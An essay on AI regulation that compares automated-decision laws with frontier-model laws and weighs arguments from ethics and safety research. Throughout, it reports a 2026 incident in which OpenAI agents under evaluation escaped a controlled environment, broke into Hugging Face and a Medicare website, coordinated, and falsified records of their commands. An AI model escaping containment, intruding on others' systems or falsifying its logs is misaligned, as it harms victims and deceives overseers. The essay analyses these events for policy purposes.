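The split between laws on automated decisions and laws on frontier models is weak evidence that the FAccT agenda's tools failed at their original purpose. No legislature replaced bias checks on hiring software with tests for cyberattacks. Colorado repealed its 2024 act before it took effect, so the repeal can't show how well the act's duties would have worked. The EU postponed its high-risk duties but kept them.

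Legislators rightly concluded that rules about automated decisions couldn't control the most serious risks of frontier models. A company could explain its decision to every job applicant and let them appeal without making its model any less useful for a cyberattack.

Yet frontier laws reuse much of the older agenda. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists their common duties, which include model or system cards, risk assessments and incident reports. Illinois accepts a system card as its transparency report and requires a list of intended uses, which the 2018 model card also included. Legislators kept documentation and outside review but dropped comparisons between groups and explanations for affected people. Frontier laws address different harms and so need different tests, but they use many of the same ways to make a company disclose and defend its results.

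It is too early to know whether these methods will work on frontier developers. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares five American governance proposals and finds no consensus on which techniques best reduce risk. One of the five, Zero Trust AI Governance, offers an alternative to having two tracks. The three civil society groups that sponsor it want companies to demonstrate compliance at every stage of development, regulators to enforce existing discrimination law, and outside auditors to have full access to data.

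### Agents that cross the line

An AI agent can move between the two tracks during one task. Suppose the retailer asks an agent to fill 20 jobs. The agent ranks the applicants, which is an automated decision. Then, to check one applicant's employment history, it exploits a flaw in her former employer's website and reads her personnel file. The rules on automated decisions cover the ranking but were not written for the break-in, and the break-in is far too small to count as a catastrophic risk.

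Agents may also do regulated work that nobody planned. A manager might tell an AI office assistant to clear her inbox, and it might reject ten job applicants who had emailed her. The EU decides whether a system is high-risk largely by its intended purpose, which in this case was handling email. Colorado's definition fits better because it covers software whose output helps make a decision about a person, regardless of the software's intended purpose. But the manager can't notify the applicants if she doesn't know that the agent rejected them.

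Defenders of the two-track approach can reply that both sets of duties can apply to the same agent. Illinois states that its duties add to those under other laws, and the EU's rules for models and for high-risk uses also apply together. This overlap answers the objection for the ranking, but not for break-ins that are serious but not catastrophic.

The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of the Illinois law, though it happened before the law's start date. Illinois will require a report within 72 hours of a "critical safety incident". Most of the definition depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack isn't known to have caused any of these. It could still qualify if a model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. METR found that agents had falsified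 some records of their commands, so the state could argue that the attack met this condition. OpenAI could answer that the falsifications were small experiments. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare website would be even less likely to qualify.

The EU's code of practice comes closer, because signatories promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days. However, the AI Act covers models that companies put on the market, and the main model in the attack was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

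In both cases the report would go to a government authority, so the owner of the computers might still not get the prompt notice that Services Australia lacked.

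## The arguments for keeping, extending or replacing the agenda

Legislators have added rules for frontier models and kept most of the rules on automated decisions, so they have avoided saying which should take priority. Researchers have debated that question openly since at least 2023. Some want to keep the FAccT agenda, some want to extend it, and others want to set up a separate regime for frontier developers.

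### Present harms and the people who cause them

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models. Three days later Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, published a reply through DAIR, a research institute that Gebru founded.

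DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argues for keeping the agenda. It holds that the harms of "so-called AI" already exist and follow from what people and companies do with automated systems, so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. The four signatories agreed with parts of the letter calling for an AI pause, such as its proposal to watermark synthetic media. But they thought it steered debate towards imagined "powerful digital minds", a phrase quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Mitchell, then at Hugging Face, called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

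The argument for focusing on existing harms is practical as well as moral. If a benefits agency uses faulty software, an investigator can find out who bought it, what went wrong and who lost money. Companies may prefer to discuss possible future accidents because nobody can investigate those yet.

The statement's account of responsibility has held up well, since a company's actions also led to the damage to Hugging Face. But that means an identifiable culprit doesn't distinguish present harms from the ones safety researchers worry about. Culprits can also be hard to find in ordinary cases. In New York, for example, nobody knows how many employers the hiring law covers.

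The claim that talk of future systems diverts attention is harder to test. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller call it the "distraction argument" and decline to judge it, but their data are relevant. Of the papers they collected from 2020 to 2025, 2,959 dealt only with ethics and 2,874 only with safety, so safety had not crowded ethics out of academic publishing. The count doesn't measure funding or political attention, though, and two of the twelve conferences it covers exist to publish work on ethics.

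Events in Europe fit the argument better, because the EU's duties for frontier models took effect while it delayed those for hiring software. But the main reason for the delay was that technical standards were unfinished. Showing diversion would require evidence that staff, funds or legislative time moved from one problem to the other.

Roytburg and Miller also describe the "scoping argument" from the other side, in which engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too general for them to know what to change in a model. This objection is weaker against the statement than against ethics research as a whole, because a company can disclose its training data or pay its data workers properly without a mathematical definition of justice.

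### The claim that AI systems lack dangerous abilities

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, a 2022 FAccT conference paper, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and others gave another argument for concentrating on the present. They pointed out that many AI systems in use don't work. Some attempt impossible tasks, such as identifying criminals from their faces. Others contain engineering mistakes, fail when conditions change, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. Critics who warn about a system's power may therefore be repeating its maker's marketing claims.

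In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh read the 2022 paper as a challenge to safety research, because worries about loss of control presume abilities that deployed systems often lack. That doubt was reasonable at the time, but it's no longer a good reason to dismiss those worries, because agents that OpenAI was only evaluating have since hacked their way out of a controlled environment (Kahn, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

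A narrower doubt remains, because the attack didn't show that agents could keep running for months while their developer tried to stop them, or that they could cause a catastrophe.

Raji's point about shoddy engineering also still holds, but the carelessness that once produced useless software can now produce harmful software. *Agents and AI Security* (MINT Research, 2026) reports that Anthropic, after intrusions by its own agents, flagged more than 10% of its production training environments for problems that included broken tasks and misconfiguration. A weak model fails at a broken task, but a capable one may look for a way around it and can end up in somebody else's computers.

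Some people still deny that the attack matters. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collects their replies: the attack was marketing, software has no intentions, and the model was only imitating its training data. Its writer, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, answers that a company can be fully responsible for a model it doesn't fully control. This is right, and it greatly weakens the replies about intentions and imitation, because a hacked company suffers the same damage whatever the software intends. Anyone who calls the attack marketing also has to explain why OpenAI would want to advertise that it had failed to notice it.

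In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport makes a more careful version of the distraction argument. He thinks that the developers' uncertain finances should probably have been the big AI story of summer 2026, and that stories about rogue agents displaced it. Reporters may well have neglected the finances, but the two subjects are connected, since a company short of money has more reason to rush its tests.

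### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for scepticism about AI hype, offer a broader defence of existing institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without anyone having to treat them as a separate species. They intend "normal technology" as a description of AI today, a forecast for the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

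In his *AI as Normal Technology* slides, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will take decades. This forecast matters most for governance because, if change comes slowly through hospitals, banks and employers, the authorities that already regulate those organisations have time to adapt. He advises policymakers to improve resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks, and to help useful AI spread. A review on Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss one another's work, describes the lesson as controlling AI "through normal order".

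oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that the reasoning jumps from "the effects arrive gradually" to "this is continuous with earlier technologies". Electricity also arrived gradually, but no power station ever looked for a way out of its own safety tests. The objection is fair, though it leaves much of the policy advice standing, and the same critic thinks some of that advice may be correct for other reasons.

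The incidents of 2026 expose a different gap, which is that slow adoption doesn't protect against an agent still inside a developer's test environment. Slow adoption gives society time to prepare for harms that come through adoption, but an agent can break into a website before anyone has adopted it. Narayanan's slides conclude that on catastrophic risk "we have work to do but we're on track". That is hard to reconcile with the fact that two leading developers lost track of what their agents were doing that summer.

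Narayanan and Kapoor have since refined their view. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that their thesis is at its core a causal account of how technology affects society and does not depend on any particular forecast. This makes the thesis easier to accept but harder to refute. They still rejected "fast takeoff", the idea that AI could improve itself very quickly. In an interview in Persuasion, Narayanan discusses whether human accountability can survive the use of AI agents at work, so he does treat agents as raising a separate question.

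Their latest technical work may prove more useful than the thesis. Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a paper, with Kapoor and Narayanan among its co-authors, that proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of attempts at 100 tasks. The first always completes the same 90 tasks and always fails the other ten. The second has a 90% chance of completing each task every time it tries. Over five attempts, the first is dependable on 90 tasks, while the second completes any given task all five times with a probability of only

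0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

Although both agents have the same average score, a firm could safely give the first one the 90 tasks it can do, but couldn't do the same with the second. Raji and her co-authors asked for just this kind of evidence, which is as relevant to a developer deciding whether to trust its agents as to a hospital buying software.

### Whose values and whose safety

Those who want to extend the agenda argue that "safe" is an incomplete description, because somebody has to decide which harms count, how much risk is acceptable and who will bear it. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former White House science adviser, made this argument in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They held that a system's safety depends on the organisations and social forces around it as well as on its design, and that technologists shouldn't make these decisions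 alone.

During the Hugging Face attack, for example, the company couldn't use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones, according to Platformer. The Trump administration had made the American developers limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. The limits protected people from attackers who might misuse the models, but they also left a victim without the models' help during an attack. Better engineering might reduce this conflict. Until it does, someone is choosing between the two groups without involving the people affected.

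The argument is weaker when almost everyone wants the same thing. People with very different politics agree that a chatbot shouldn't help anyone make a pathogen, and whether it can is a question for biologists. But deciding how much risk is acceptable, or how many legitimate researchers a safeguard may inconvenience, still depends on values.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh make a complementary case in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of safety research. They found much work on practical problems in current systems, such as robustness to unusual inputs, and warned that defining safety as preventing human extinction drives away people who could contribute. The breadth of existing work strengthens the case for cooperation, but researchers can cooperate widely on reliability and still make little progress on agents that deceive their developers.

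### What an extended agenda would add

Laura Weidinger and others offer the most developed method in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They propose testing at three layers: what a system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society and institutions once it is widely used.

Suppose a medical chatbot gives correct advice in 95% of cases, to fluent and less fluent speakers of English alike. A test of its capability finds no difference between the two groups. But if 90% of the fluent speakers understand and follow correct advice, against 60% of the others, then the shares who end up doing the right thing are

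0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% and 0.95 × 0.60 = 57%.

The second layer would show this gap. The third might show that hospitals had cut their interpreters because the chatbot seemed to serve everyone equally well.

Roytburg and Miller want benchmarks that test for safety and fairness together. For example, a model might pass a test only if it both resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat its safeguards) and treats groups equally. Combining the two makes sense because a safeguard can itself discriminate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Weidinger's earlier observation that methods for reducing toxic language had biased models against marginalised groups.

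The choice of measure still matters in a combined test. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests in standard English and 4% of those in a regional dialect. The model then answers 99% and 96% of them respectively, which gives an impact ratio of 0.97, well above the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. Yet the filter is four times as likely to block a harmless request in the dialect.

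The table lists these proposals and others from the two studies beside the agenda's five tools. The pairing is an inference, since the proposals come from separate papers.

| Existing tool | What it would add | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | Tests of whether safeguards block some groups more than others | Developers and their auditors |
| Explanation requirement | Checks of a model's stated reasons against its internal activity | Auditors with access to the model |
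| Documentation | Results on how people use a system and what happens to them, beside its test scores | Developers and deployers |
| Ethics review board | A say for affected people in deciding which risks are acceptable | Developers, or a regulator |
| Human oversight | Tests of many agents together, since agents that behave well alone may not do so in a group | Developers |

Researchers have barely begun to study the problem in the last row, the collective safety of AI systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers that addressed it and engaged with both fields. Yet hundreds of cooperating agents took part in the year's most serious incident.

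The fourth row is the most open to abuse. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that some researchers worry about "pluralism washing", in which a company collects many people's opinions and adjusts its model without giving those people any more power. Axon's ethics board is a warning. A panel of affected people that can only advise would give a developer more information but no new obligation. Those who argue for extending the agenda on grounds of power therefore need to say what authority the panel would have, and the proposals are much vaguer about that than about tests.

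### How far apart the two research fields are

An extended agenda needs people who understand both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. Two studies suggest there are few such people, though their headline figures need careful interpretation.

Roytburg and Miller's main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. They used keywords to label each author's work as safety, ethics or mixed, then linked every pair of authors who had written a paper together. Pairs with the same label made up 83.1% of the links.

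This figure seems to leave out everyone with a mixed record. Safety authors had 73.5% of their links with other safety authors, and ethics authors had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics authors. If mixed authors don't count, then for every link across the divide there are 0.735/0.265 ≈ 2.77 links between safety authors and 0.682/0.318 ≈ 2.14 between ethics authors. The overall share is

(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1%,

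which is exactly the published result. The same calculation also reproduces the study's figure of 71.2% for a network that links papers instead of people.

Specialists in one field seldom write with specialists in the other. But of the 4,564 researchers in the network, all of whom had at least two papers, 2,328 (51%) were mixed authors, who have used the vocabulary of both fields. Some of them may have done so only in passing, because a single keyword from the other field is enough for a mixed label.

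Roytburg and Miller also conclude that a few people hold the fields together, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. When they shuffled the labels at random, that figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from the usual structure of research networks, in which a few people write with many others. Better evidence of separation is that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels, which is a real but moderate gap.

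In a March 2026 study, which they later revised, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what papers contain instead of who wrote them. They used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to score nearly all of the 3,555 papers from 1 to 4 on two scales. "Engagement" measures how seriously a paper discusses the other field's positions, and "integration" measures how far it combines the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% of papers as disengaged, meaning that they scored 1 or 2 on both scales.

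Using a model as a classifier makes it possible to read thousands of papers consistently, but somebody has to check whether it reads them correctly. The two researchers scored 272 papers themselves and compared the results using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In a simplified case with two categories, suppose the model and a person each call 80% of papers disengaged. They would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of papers by chance, so agreeing on 83% gives a kappa of only about 0.47.

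The first comparison produced modest kappas of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own scores when they found its reasons persuasive. This raised the kappas to 0.68 and 0.62. The first pair is the better guide to the model's accuracy, because the researchers had seen the model's answers by the second comparison.

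The errors probably don't overturn the main result. If 3% of the papers the model classified as disengaged were misclassified, correcting those roughly 100 papers would raise the share that engages with the other field from 4.6% to about 7.5%.

The meaning of "disengaged" is a bigger problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields, but they can't detect a refusal from their scores. A paper on noisy images, for example, has no reason to mention hiring discrimination. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers referred to the other field, usually briefly. Only 32 papers were openly hostile, meaning that they mainly attacked the other side's framing, and 26 of those were from ethics.

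Few papers combine the fields. Of the 59 that did so most fully, none worked on making models robust to attack, compared with 20% of the papers that did not engage with the other field. Papers that did engage often named discrimination as a danger, but they seemed less likely than the rest to offer methods for reducing it. Most of them discussed values and governance. Researchers therefore still need to build most of the joint tests that an extended agenda requires, and the people with the right technical skills mostly work in only one of the two fields.

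### A separate regime for frontier developers

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and others argued that frontier AI needs special rules for three reasons. A model can develop dangerous abilities that its developer doesn't expect, the developer may not be able to prevent misuse once the model is in use, and a model that is stolen or published can spread too widely to be withdrawn. They proposed safety standards, a requirement that developers register with the government and report to it, and an authority with power to enforce the standards, perhaps through licences. Developers would assess a model's risks before release and let outside experts examine the model.

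The argument about timing has become much stronger since 2023. Shivam notes in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* (2026) that one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was internal to OpenAI. Rules that apply only once a company sells a product or uses it to make decisions about people would have taken effect too late.

Ziosi and colleagues examine whether existing standards could govern advanced AI instead. The main international standards for managing AI risks, ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001, date from 2023 and deal mostly with narrow AI (systems built for one purpose). Under such standards, an organisation usually starts by stating the system's intended use, its boundaries and the people it affects. As with a model card, a bank can do this for a credit score, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't do it with any confidence. The standards also give little guidance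 on dividing responsibility among the companies that adapt such a model, connect it to tools or sell it under other names.

These are gaps in the standards, and new editions could fill some of them. Ziosi and colleagues keep the usual stages of risk management (planning, then identifying, analysing, evaluating and reducing risks) and list the unsolved problems at each stage. They class some of these problems as failures to apply methods that people already agree on. The claim that standards for narrow AI don't fit frontier systems is well supported, but it doesn't follow that regulators must start again.

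Deciding what risk is acceptable is harder. Under American aviation rules, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing shouldn't exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet that flies 100 million hours a year would have such a failure about once a decade. Frontier developers instead tend to name a capability, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon, and promise safeguards for any model that has it. Outsiders learn what the company is watching for, but not how probable harm is or what probability the company would accept.

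Many developers also measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds compared with some baseline. If the baseline is a competitor's latest model, the total can rise without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose each new model may be up to 10% riskier than the one before it. After ten releases the risk could be

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times its original level. Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who compare this to a frog in slowly heating water.

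### The criticism of company safety frameworks

A separate regime depends on the quality of its standards, and companies currently write most of these themselves. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, but the views are their own.

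An assessment of the five frameworks found that none included a process for estimating the probability of disaster, before or after safeguards. The frameworks list dangers that the companies foresaw but contain little about dangers the companies may have missed. They also tend to treat a test result as showing everything a model can do, though a test establishes only the minimum.

A simple calculation shows what such a framework leaves out. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability. Its test detects the ability 80% of the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is

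(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 4.8%.

A framework that records only that the model is below the threshold omits this remaining 4.8%. That risk might be tolerable for a minor fault, but no airline could accept it for a crash.

An obvious objection is that any such numbers would be guesses, because nobody has records of AI systems deceiving their developers comparable to the decades of records aircraft engineers have on how parts fail. Collman and colleagues answer that a stated guess is better than a hidden one, because others can criticise it. They are right, but a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to guess low. They suggest that developers could share the estimates in closed sessions with auditors and regulators who have the power to stop the work, which would deal with that temptation better than publication alone.

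The five frameworks date from December 2023 to March 2025, and companies have since revised several of them, so some details of the criticism are out of date. Part of the criticism was that Anthropic had dropped a promise to prepare for a pause in training. In February 2026 the company went further and weakened its promise to pause.

Collman and colleagues believe that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, but readers can accept the criticism without sharing that belief. It is a particular problem for frontier laws, because a law like Illinois's mainly has auditors check whether a company followed its own framework. Even a perfect audit of this kind won't produce an estimate of total risk if the framework doesn't contain one.

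### Whether the older tools should go

None of the leading arguments for a separate regime involves abolishing bias audits or rights to an explanation. Anderljung and others propose rules for a small class of highly capable models and leave other systems to other rules. Collman and colleagues criticise company frameworks and don't discuss hiring software. Ziosi and colleagues count inequality from biased outputs among the risks of frontier AI, and treat model cards as a useful practice that too few organisations follow.

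The new methods also couldn't do the old work. Ziosi and colleagues find that capability thresholds are poorly suited to violations of fundamental rights, because testing a model's performance may not reveal those violations. A model doesn't become discriminatory at a certain level of capability. Some researchers have proposed thresholds for discrimination anyway, while others doubt that anyone can translate such harms into the terms of risk management.

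In Colorado, pressure to remove older rules came from a developer's lawsuit, which the Justice Department supported. Pressure has also come from the federal administration, which objects to state regulation of AI in general. Supporters of the FAccT agenda who treat safety researchers as their main opponents may be mistaken.

There is still a conflict over money and staff. A regulator with 20 technical experts has to divide them between examining hiring software and inspecting frontier developers. New York's consumer agency cited limited resources when defending its enforcement of the hiring law. If a government moved half of such an agency's experts to frontier work without replacing them, the distraction argument would be correct about that government, even if its fears about frontier systems were well founded.
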